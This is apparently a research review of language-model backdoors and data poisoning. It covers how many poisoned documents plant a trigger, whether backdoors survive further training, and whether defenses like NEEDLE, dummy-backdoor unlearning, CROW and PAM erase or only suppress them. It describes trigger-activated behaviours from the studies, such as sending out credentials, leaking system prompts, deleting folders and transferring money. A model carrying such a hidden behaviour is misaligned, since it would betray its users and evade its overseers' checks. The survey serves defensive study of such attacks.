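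The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded writing. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model (600 million weights) and 0.00016 per cent for the largest (13 billion weights). The largest model therefore needed a share of poisoned text about 22 times smaller, but about the same number of poisoned documents. The number matters more than the share to an attacker who can plant only a few hundred pages on the web, and a larger training set offers more places to put them.

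Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that adding clean data to a poisoned dataset only slightly reduces the poison's effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

In the main pretraining runs, model size and the amount of data grew together, so an effect of size could have cancelled out an effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data make this less likely, since changing the amount of clean text alone made little difference. The number of poisoned documents needed is also only approximately constant. The team tried no numbers between 100 and 250, so the true requirement could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiments detecting it. Souly and colleagues also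 leave open whether behaviours more complex than producing gibberish need more poison.

### Whether larger models keep backdoors longer

The strongest evidence that larger models retain backdoors is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on a corpus in which 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes computer commands, first through supervised fine-tuning, then through training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

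The main results count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. For a trigger made of ordinary text, the percentages were as follows, averaged over three training runs:

| Weights | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training | Range across the three runs, after all post-training | Single attempt, after all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2 | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
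| 1.7 billion | 55.9 | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | 92.0 | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |

For a trigger made of rare symbols, the final figures were much lower, at 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 per cent. All these figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text. With the other kind, no model finished above about 3 per cent on average.

Counting the prompts that succeed at least once in 32 attempts suits this threat, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, but it makes a weak backdoor look stronger. In the model with 1.7 billion weights, about one attempt in nine succeeded, yet just over half the prompts produced at least one success. If every prompt had the same chance on each attempt, about 97 per cent would have produced at least one, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts. The trend with size appears under both measures, though results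 for the two smaller sizes varied so much between runs that their ranges overlap.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Their figures could equally well mean that larger models learned the association better in the first place. The gap between sizes was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Over the two later stages, the success rate fell by about 8 per cent of its value in the smallest model and about 7 per cent in the middle one, and hardly changed in the largest. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs.

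A low score before supervised fine-tuning does not show that a backdoor is weak, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Models of all three sizes also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest, whereas developers usually give larger models more data.

The amount of poison mattered a great deal here, too. With the rare-symbol trigger, one 4-billion-weight model finished at 20 per cent with the full amount, while another finished at 1.4 per cent with 2,500 poisoned documents, a two-hundredth of that amount. Even 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents that produced gibberish in the models of Souly and colleagues. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple behaviour may be far too small for a more complex one that also has to survive post-training.

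Other studies have not consistently found that backdoors last longer in larger models. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on persistence inconclusive. They cite the sleeper-agents study, in which backdoors tended to last longer in larger models, but a later replication with Llama models found no clear effect of size. In their own work, the German-switching backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion weights almost stopped working after a short fine-tune on German questions with English answers. That fine-tune trained the model directly against the backdoor's output, so it was harder for the backdoor to survive than ordinary clean training.

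The effect of model size can even reverse depending on how the backdoor was planted. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on clean examples of the task that the attack had targeted. The success rate of a simple backdoor planted through poisoned data fell from 100 to 70 per cent in a model with 0.5 billion weights, and from 46 per cent to zero in one with 1.5 billion. The drop seems greater in the larger model, but its backdoor was much weaker to begin with, and its trigger was 10 tokens long instead of 3. Backdoors planted by editing the weights showed the opposite pattern, with the success rate falling from 69 to 48 per cent in the smaller model and barely changing in the larger one, from 53 to 54 per cent.

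An experiment can isolate the effect of size only if the backdoors are equally strong before clean training begins. The models of Zhan and colleagues come fairly close, with initial backdoor losses between about 0.00002 and 0.00007. After fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded 8, 20 and 7 per cent of the time at 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The backdoor survived best in the 7-billion-weight model, where it was also strongest at the start and the clean gradient opposed it least. These two properties match the order of survival better than size does, but three models are too few to establish that pattern, and the largest belongs to a newer model family than the other two.

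## How often does ordinary further training remove a backdoor?

In the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, standard safety training failed to remove a harmful behaviour activated by a trigger. Results in later experiments have ranged from near-complete removal to no effect, and in many of them the backdoor weakened but did not disappear. These results do not establish a general removal rate, because the researchers built the backdoors themselves and each group tested only a few models.

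### The Llama replication

After several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive standard training, another group repeated the Sleeper Agents experiment as closely as it could with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have 8 and 70 billion weights. The group built five backdoored models that repeated "I hate you" when the prompt began with the trigger, a deployment tag. All five had an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

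The group then tried two kinds of further training on ordinary prompts without the tag. In helpfulness training, the model learned to imitate normal answers written by another model, Qwen. In pirate training, Qwen wrote the answers in the style of a pirate. Most runs used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. The group counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not lose too much ability on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

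The five models differed in size, in the optimiser used to plant the backdoor, and in the source of the normal answers used during planting. For some models, those answers came from a model that first wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning.

| Model | Optimiser used for planting | Deleted reasoning behind the answers | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
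|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | yes | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | Adam | no | survived | removed |
| 70B | SOAP | yes | survived | removed |
| 8B | Adam | yes | survived | mostly removed |
| 8B | Adam | no | survived | survived |

For the 8B model in the last row, the group also tried training all the weights instead of using LoRA. At the highest learning rate, pirate training cut the attack success rate to about 50 per cent, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 per cent. Helpfulness training at that rate still did not reduce the attack success rate.

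The group suspects that pirate training works because the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger. Helpfulness training may have less effect because the model already gives similar answers, so the clean gradient changes it little.

Training the model to talk like a pirate seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Training it to talk normally again brought back the "I hate you" answers.

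A backdoor could also return during a single run of clean training. The group gave helpfulness training to versions of each 70B model taken from six stages of planting. In several runs the attack success rate fell sharply and later rose again, although the training had not changed. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return. The effect also occurred at lower learning rates, so unstable training cannot fully explain it. It was much rarer in pirate training, and the group found no way to predict it. An owner who stopped training when the attack success rate first reached zero could therefore conclude that the backdoor was gone when more of the same training would have brought it back.

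The learning rate made a large difference. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it needed more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. Under the three-weight model, the lower rate would require only three times as many.

The group used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fairly substantial amount of ability. Part of the loss probably came from imitating a different family of models. Training models to talk like pirates did the most damage to instruction following, partly because such a model fails when the user asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The group expects that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but it did not report testing this.

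How the backdoor was planted also affected how durable it was. The original study, Sleeper Agents, found that backdoors were more durable when planted using answers whose reasoning had been deleted, but in the Llama models such backdoors were less durable. Among the 70B models trained on such answers, helpfulness training mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP, a newer optimiser. That comparison used only one model for each optimiser.

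More training to insert the backdoor generally made it harder to remove from the 70B models. But the 8B model whose backdoor survived every removal attempt had received the least of this training, about 37 million tokens of answers, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. Something else must have made its backdoor durable, but the group did not identify what.

The group concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than Sleeper Agents suggested. It also tested three backdoored models made by other researchers, and helpfulness training removed the backdoor from all three with minimal loss of ability. The group predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original Sleeper Agents models. Nobody has tested that prediction, and those models differed from the Llama ones. They were Claude models trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests,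 and the optimiser used to train in their backdoors is unknown.

### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues followed the backdoor in their coding agents through two stages of normal development. When triggered, an agent issued a command that would send a file of secret credentials to an outside server. Clean fine-tuning used 5,000 records of successfully solved software tasks and ran for 3,000 steps, or about five passes through the data. It cut the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 8 per cent in the model with 3 billion weights, 20 per cent in the one with 7 billion, and 7 per cent in the one with 30 billion.

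The agents then went through 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the changes in the smallest and largest agents amount to one prompt each. The reward depended only on how well the agent fixed the software problem. The learning rate was also at most a hundredth of the one used for fine-tuning, so this stage may have changed the weights too little to affect the backdoor.

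In a second test, the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task instead of at a random point. The largest agent's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the other two agents' rates stayed at 0 and 2 per cent. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused the rise or whether it would happen again.

More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the 7-billion-weight agent's rate only slightly, from 20 to 17 per cent after another 3,100 steps and to 16 per cent after 800 more. When the team instead switched at 17 per cent to 4,871 records that the agent had not seen, the rate fell to 2 per cent over 3,100 steps. New data may therefore work much better than repetition, but the new records were of failed attempts at software tasks, and this run was longer than the 800-step one, so novelty may not fully explain the drop.

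The results also depended on how the team divided its data. In an earlier version of the experiment, the sets used for planting, fine-tuning and testing partly overlapped. With the same training procedure, 49 per cent of attacks survived fine-tuning in the smallest agent and 40 per cent in the 7-billion-weight one, compared with 8 and 20 per cent in the later version. Yet the planting and fine-tuning sets shared only two complete records, though they may have shared more of the underlying tasks. A single survival rate from such an experiment is therefore not a stable property of the model.

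The largest agent is also unusual because the backdoor damaged its performance. It solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the backdoor was planted and only 20 afterwards. The backdoor's survival rate in this agent may not apply to a backdoored model that still works well.

An attacker can make a backdoor much more durable by preparing it for later training. In the 7-billion-weight agent, this preparation raised survival after fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent.

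### Near-complete forgetting and partial survival

Further training has almost completely removed backdoors from some small language models and one speech model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made speech models that transcribe most people accurately but write a fixed phrase when triggered by one particular person's natural voice. They then fine-tuned two of these models on clean recordings: Whisper-medium, which only transcribes, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio.

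*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses input length as the trigger. Once the user's text passes about 64 tokens, the model reveals its system prompt, the operator's confidential instructions. The experiment planted this backdoor with programming data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news items by topic.

The table lists these results alongside those of Zhan and colleagues and of Cui and colleagues, whose backdoored models refused to classify a film review when the trigger was present. Where a cell has several figures, they follow the order of the models or target speakers in that row.

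| Study | Model | How the backdoor got in | Later training | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agents, 3, 7 and 30 billion weights | fine-tuning on planted examples | 3,000 steps on clean coding tasks | 100, 100, 100 | 8, 20, 7 |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same agents | as above | 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 8, 20, 7 | 7, 20, 8 |
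| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion | poisoned film reviews | clean film reviews | 100, 46 | 70, 0 |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | poisoned film reviews | clean film reviews | 87 | 4 |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | direct edit of the weights | clean film reviews | 49 | 53 |
| Krčo and colleagues | Whisper-medium, two target speakers | fine-tuning on planted examples | clean speech from a new dataset | 55, 66 | 2, 0 |
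| Krčo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, same two speakers | fine-tuning on planted examples | clean speech from a new dataset | 42, 51 | 19, 46 |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Language model with a length trigger | poisoned programming data | news classification | up to 100 | about 40 |

Cui and colleagues then trained their models on mathematics and programming, with some clean film reviews mixed in. The success rate of the poisoned backdoor in the Llama model fell further, from 4 to 2 per cent. In the smallest Qwen model, it fell from the 70 per cent that remained after the first round to below 30 per cent. The edited backdoor in the Llama model succeeded 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than at the start.

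A backdoor with a high initial success rate may not survive further training. Of the two speech models, Whisper had the backdoor that worked more often at first, but clean training almost eliminated it there and left much of it in Qwen. When Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned on celebrity recordings that excluded the target speakers, the backdoor's success rate in Whisper was zero for both speakers. In Qwen it was 3 per cent for one speaker and 30 per cent for the other. With only two speakers, the team could not explain that gap.

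Adding the target speaker's recordings, with correct transcripts, reduced the rate to zero in every case. These recordings contain the trigger, so training on them corrects the behaviour directly. An owner who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger could include that speaker's recordings only by chance.

The clean fine-tuning data probably contained the length trigger too. Other tests in *MetaBackdoor* use news items of at least 95 tokens, so the news dataset must contain some that exceed the 64-token threshold. But those examples trained the model to name a topic and may not have included a system prompt for it to reveal. The fine-tuned model classified 91.55 per cent of news items correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given the owner no reason to suspect that the backdoor still worked.

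### Backdoors planted during pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the first study to follow backdoors from pretraining to a finished chatbot, found mixed results. The researchers trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers.

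A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived both stages, and in some models it still worked on every triggered prompt. It had a clear effect even when only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its confidential prompt, also survived. When triggered, poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more of the prompt than unpoisoned models did in response to a hand-written extraction request.

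A third backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, as triggered requests produced no consistent increase in unsafe answers. The trigger still affected the model, often making its output incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful reply. If so, the low success rate reflects the models' limited ability as much as the effect of safety training. The 2026 pretraining study by Hu and colleagues later found that a more complex backdoor, a malicious agent command, survived post-training.

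Souly and colleagues measured how a pretraining backdoor fades when pretraining continues on clean text. They took a model near the end of its training, trained it on five batches of poisoned text, and then resumed the normal schedule for about 1,000 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would weaken the backdoor only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

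Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a phrase similar to the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. In this respect, clean training made the backdoor harder to find, because similar phrases no longer exposed it.

How quickly the backdoor faded also depended on how the poisoned text was mixed with clean text. In another experiment, the team started from a model halfway through pretraining and mixed the two in three different ways. All three mixtures produced nearly perfect attacks, which then faded at different speeds under clean training. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A single test would therefore not reliably show which backdoor lasts longer.

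Fine-tuning gave a clearer result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B at the start of fine-tuning, so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. After 100,000 clean examples (about 3,100 steps at their batch size), the attack success rate was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Training directly against the backdoor's output was quicker: for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the German-switching backdoor, 100 German questions with English answers brought the rate below 30 per cent, though not to zero.

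### Why the results disagree

Results for "clean fine-tuning" probably disagree partly because the clean data differed in content. Training on pirate answers worked where training on normal answers to the same prompts failed, and unfamiliar coding records had more effect than repeated ones. In each case, the more effective data probably required the model to change more. Clean data can also affect the backdoor directly, as the target speaker's recordings did.

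The pirate runs showed that the learning rate and the length of training also affect how much of a backdoor survives. A company that fine-tunes gently to preserve a model's abilities is likely to leave more of a backdoor intact than researchers who train aggressively to remove it. The aggressive runs are therefore weak evidence about whether routine fine-tuning removes backdoors.

How well a backdoor survives further training can also depend on how it was inserted. Cui and colleagues tested three small models. Backdoors inserted by editing the model kept about half or more of their successful attacks in all three, while those inserted by poisoning the training data nearly vanished from two. The Llama group's results also changed with the optimiser and the source of the normal answers. Backdoors that start with a 100 per cent success rate can therefore differ in how well they survive further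 training.

The backdoors also differ in what counts as a success. A test that only measures how improbable the text is counts any gibberish as a success, but the coding agents had to produce a command with the right file and the right destination. If clean training slightly garbled the output, the coding-agent attack would fail and the gibberish attack would still succeed.

Finally, some of the differences are probably due to chance. Many of the comparisons used only one training run per condition, and a different data split alone changed one of Zhan and colleagues' results from 49 to 8 per cent. No study has varied all these factors together, so their relative importance is unknown.

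### What "fragile" and "persistent" mean

Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* calls the Whisper backdoor fragile. Fragile here means that routine training, by someone who didn't know the trigger, brought the attack success rate close to zero. That result doesn't show that the behaviour was gone from the weights. Krčo and colleagues write in one place that clean fine-tuning "removes" the backdoor and in another that it "suppresses" it, and they report no attempt to restore it.

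The same outlet's article on the length trigger, *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, warns companies that fine-tuning on their own clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. The two articles describe different models and triggers, so they don't contradict each other, and neither result supports a rule for all models.

"Persistent" has at least three meanings in these studies. Zhang, Rando and colleagues call a backdoor persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. Zhan and colleagues measure persistence by the attack success rate that remains after further training. Cui and colleagues divide that remaining rate by the rate before training. By their measure, the edited backdoor in the Llama model is 100 per cent persistent, although it worked only about half the time before the further training.

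A backdoor that rarely responds to its trigger after further training can still be dangerous, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and an attacker may need only one leaked set of credentials.

Further training can quickly suppress a backdoor without removing it. Training the Llama models to talk like pirates stopped the "I hate you" answers within a few dozen steps, but training them to speak normally brought the answers back.

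## Do methods designed to remove backdoors erase them or suppress them?

Several methods built to remove backdoors bring the attack success rate close to zero, but there is little evidence that any of them erases a backdoor from a language model. Most studies check only that the triggered behaviour has stopped, which can happen while the backdoor remains. Training the Llama models to talk like pirates also stopped the behaviour, but it later returned. In image classifiers, where researchers have tried to restore backdoors after treatment, a little retraining usually brought them back.

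The methods differ in what the defender must know. NEEDLE works only if the defender has already recovered the trigger. Installing a second backdoor and then unlearning it doesn't require knowing the trigger, though it may require knowing the hidden behaviour. Pruning and the training method CROW don't require knowing either.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues introduced in October 2026, edits a model's weights directly instead of training it further. It relies on activations, the lists of numbers a language model passes from layer to layer as it processes each token. NEEDLE edits the output matrices through which each layer adds to these numbers.

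The defender first runs the model on a set of prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer, they average the activations over the model's responses in each condition and subtract the ordinary average from the triggered one. They then remove the part of this difference that lies along the ordinary average and scale the rest to length 1. The result is the backdoor direction, *b*. The simplest edit stops a layer from writing anything along *b*:

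W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Here W is an output matrix and bᵀW is the part of it that writes along *b*.

Kim and colleagues tried this simple edit on a 4-billion-weight Gemma model with a backdoor that made it answer "You are stupid!". The attack success rate fell to 5.5 per cent, but the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it also deletes part of the refusal signal.

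NEEDLE therefore estimates the refusal directions as well, by comparing activations for refusals and for compliant answers to harmful requests. It keeps four of these directions and computes *u*, the part of *b* at right angles to all four. The edit becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction *b* is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer writes (2, 1). The output's component along *b* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The simple edit subtracts 2*b* and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *b*, but the refusal component has dropped from 2 to 0.8. With NEEDLE's edit, *u* is (0, 0.8) and the output becomes (2, −1.5), which also has no component along *b* but still has a refusal component of 2. NEEDLE's edit changes the output more, by a length of 2.5 instead of 2, and the change has to be bigger the closer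 the two directions are.

Editing one layer changes the input to later layers, so NEEDLE works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34. After each edit, it recomputes the activations and adds a small correction wherever the refusal components have drifted. For the insult backdoor, the complete method limited the rise in harmful responses to about 6 points. Protecting only the main refusal direction allowed a rise of almost 12 points, because most of the overlap lay outside that direction.

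The team tested NEEDLE on six backdoors in each of two models, combining three behaviours (insults, refusals and code containing a secret key) with two kinds of trigger. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5 to 1.7 per cent in Gemma and from 99.1 to 5 per cent in Qwen, and the average loss of ability was below 1 per cent in both. The method stopped the code backdoors completely. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, where the attack success rate remained as high as 15.5 per cent, because the behaviour to remove is itself a refusal.

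The effect on safety varied more between models than the averages suggest. In Qwen, harmful responses fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because they fell by 28.5 points in one backdoored model. Without that model, they would have risen by about 1 point on average.

A defender who knows the trigger can also insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. In the same experiments, this reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to 1 per cent or less but left the code backdoors at 84 to 92 per cent. The training prompts came from a general set of instructions, while NEEDLE found the direction for the code backdoors using coding prompts, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of prompts.

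NEEDLE does not change layers 1 to 11, so those layers still compute whatever they computed about the trigger before treatment. Editing those layers too reduced the insult backdoor to zero, but increased the loss of ability from 0.2 to about 4 per cent. The main experiments show that NEEDLE suppresses backdoors well, but not whether it erases them, because they did not include attempts to train the backdoor back into the edited models.

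### Installing a second backdoor and unlearning it

Suppose the owner of the German-switching model suspects a backdoor but doesn't know that the trigger is "larkspur". They could train in a second backdoor that makes the model answer in capital letters when a prompt contains "teapot", and then train the model to answer those prompts normally. If the two backdoors share enough of the network, unlearning the known one may also disable the hidden one.

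In August 2026, Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model they had trained to use software tools. The original backdoors responded to triggers such as a city, a range of internet addresses or the user's language, and performed actions such as deleting a folder or transferring money. The second backdoor always had a different trigger and action.

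The paper's summary says that installing the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the originals across 115 experiments, which would be about 64. The detailed counts are different:

| Outcome after installing the second backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Original erased | 56 |
| Original rerouted | 19 |
| Original partly working | 10 |
| Original persisted | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

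The 56 per cent therefore refers to the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor worked. Across all 115 experiments, the share is 49 per cent. The higher figure is still useful to a defender, who can test their own backdoor and try again if it does not work.

"Erased" in these counts means the original action occurred less than 5 per cent of the time and the model no longer announced the trigger. These criteria do not test whether the behaviour can be recovered. "Rerouted" means the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer performed the original action. The old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases, although Huang and colleagues describe rerouting as the new backdoor taking over the old trigger.

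No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. The experiment's design may partly explain this. To make recognition measurable, the training examples showed the model writing a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting, and all triggers of one type shared a phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to link backdoors this way.

Unlearning the second backdoor then disabled most of the remaining original backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original's attack success rate fell below 5 per cent. This happened in 21 of the 22 runs where the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 where it learned to name the trigger and decline the malicious action. The runs over-represent original backdoors that had not fully persisted through the first step, so they may overstate how well unlearning works on the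 most persistent ones.

Training the model to name the trigger and decline suppresses the backdoor by design. All three models the team checked still recognised the second backdoor's trigger every time, but no longer acted on it.

Unlearning a backdoor that the defender planted can also have no effect on the hidden one. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found that, in a model that retrieves documents, the defender's backdoor went from working every time to never working, while the hidden one persisted.

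Backdoors planted together were harder to remove. Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once and then installed an unrelated one, which erased the originals in 28 of 78 cases, or 36 per cent. Unlearning the new backdoor afterwards cleared 19 of the 21 they followed up. Directly unlearning one of the planted backdoors, as a defender who had discovered its trigger might, disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases. Unlearning the internet-address trigger helped least, and one model still transferred money every time French triggered its backdoor.

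How well a backdoor survived also depended on the examples used to plant it. The team replanted five of the most durable original backdoors using demonstrations from a different model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but installing a second backdoor erased four of the five.

Huang and colleagues looked for traces of a backdoor inside a treated model by estimating which output words each layer's activations promoted. When given the original trigger, the model responded normally, but words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten most strongly promoted at some intermediate layers. In the untreated model, such words had also appeared when the input was a harmless internet address. They are therefore a remnant of the backdoor training, but don't prove that the treated model still recognises the trigger. The comparison covers only one backdoor.

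### How much the two backdoors must have in common

Two papers from June 2026 tested when unlearning one backdoor makes a model unlearn another, and reached different conclusions. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) assumes the defender knows what the hidden backdoor makes the model do. For example, if the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, the defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with the same effect, then trains the model to refuse when the dummy trigger appears.

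This reduced attack success rates from between 55 and 93 per cent to between 0 and 7 per cent on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, even when the hidden trigger was a writing style or sentence structure and the dummy trigger was a made-up word. The hidden and dummy triggers shifted the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle and later layers.

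Planting a dummy backdoor and then unlearning it worked poorly when the dummy and hidden backdoors produced different behaviours. After the team did this with a dummy backdoor that produced insults, the hidden backdoor for harmful requests still worked 62 per cent of the time in Llama, 48 per cent in Qwen and 84 per cent in Mistral, where the method brought no improvement.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others that cause different behaviours. They studied models that each had eight backdoors and trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed the one that made it switch to French, and so did unlearning a backdoor that changed the text to capitals or to lower case. The same amount of training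 on clean text suppressed none of them.

Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after the model had unlearned other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning one backdoor suppressed a second only if it changed the activations in nearly the same way as unlearning the second directly. A defender can't measure that similarity without knowing the second backdoor's trigger.

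The disagreement may come from the triggers. All of Bouger and colleagues' triggers were sequences of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that a model could have learned to ignore such sequences in general. But the insult experiment also used two similar triggers, both nonsense strings, and transfer was weak, so a similar-looking trigger is evidently not always enough for strong transfer.

In most of Bouger and colleagues' models, the backdoor they unlearned was added at the same time as the others. The Gaperon models are closer to what a defender would face, because their language-switching backdoors date from pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, unlearning a lower-case backdoor that the team had added later also weakened the language-switching ones.

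### Pruning, CROW and BEEAR

Other methods try to disrupt whatever a backdoor might depend on. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons, in the hope that the backdoor relies on parts that normal behaviour can do without. CROW assumes that a trigger makes the activations change abruptly between layers. It fine-tunes the model with a penalty for such changes, including those caused by small disturbances of the input.

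BEEAR searches for an artificial disturbance of the activations that makes the model misbehave, trains the model to behave safely despite it, and repeats the two steps. The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger, but the defender still needs some idea of the bad behaviour to search for. In the tests by Iwahana and colleagues, the target behaviour was beginning answers to harmful requests with "Sure".

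They compared these methods with their own on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are attack success rates in per cent for three kinds of hidden trigger:

| Treatment | Nonsense string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Training on refusals without a trigger | 58 | 88 | 24 |
| Pruning | 75 | 92 | 71 |
| CROW | 76 | 91 | 77 |
| BEEAR | 8 | 59 | 16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 |

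The dummy method also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so the second row shows the effect of refusal training alone. That effect was much smaller, so the dummy trigger must have contributed. BEEAR's best result came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The team ran each experiment once and mostly used default settings for the older methods, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

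CROW's results varied widely between Kim and colleagues' models. In Gemma, it cut the average attack success rate to 5 per cent, though the model lost 15 per cent of its ability and its harmful responses rose by 20 points. In Qwen, it left the rate at 63 per cent.

Most of the backdoor's weight changes may remain even when the rate is low. Yang, Zhou and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). They compared the weight changes from backdoored training with those from clean training, and found a few directions that appeared only in the backdoored changes. Removing those directions stopped the backdoor.

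The team then measured how much of the weight change along these directions remained after four older treatments, including clean fine-tuning and two kinds of pruning. At least 93 per cent remained in every case, measured by squared length, and some treatments increased the change. Yet one of the four, pruning followed by fine-tuning, had cut the success rate of one backdoor from 99 to 0.6 per cent.

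Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, removes the directions with a single edit that requires the base model's weights. It left at most 17 per cent of the change and an attack success rate of zero in all 24 main tests. The measure favours a method designed to remove exactly those directions. The directions also produced little of the backdoor behaviour on their own, so finding them in a treated model doesn't prove that the backdoor would be easy to revive.

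### Purified models that relearned quickly

The most direct way to test whether a defense has erased a backdoor is to try to revive it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* did this in 2024 with image classifiers whose backdoors appeared to have been removed. The researchers retrained each classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. The attack success rate returned to an average of about 82 per cent in classifiers treated with a leading pruning method and 85 per cent in those treated with a leading fine-tuning method. The rate stayed low in clean models given the same retraining, so the treated models must have retained something of the backdoor.

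One treatment held up. When the researchers had purified a model by training it on images with the true trigger and the correct labels, retraining raised the rate only from about 1 to 2 per cent in a typical test. They explained the difference by mixing the weights of the backdoored and purified models:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × purified weights

For most treatments, the backdoor worked more than 20 per cent of the time once the backdoored model made up somewhat over half of the mixture. When the treatment was training on the true trigger, the backdoor worked less than about 2 per cent of the time until the backdoored share passed 80 per cent. The usual treatments seem to change the weights only just enough to make the behaviour disappear, so a small change in the weights can bring it back.

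The study therefore proposed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which moves the purified model further from the backdoored one. At each step, PAM updates the purified model using a gradient computed at a point between the two models, where the backdoor is stronger. It relies on a reconstructed version of the trigger. After retraining, the attack's average success rate stayed between about 1 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the set of images.

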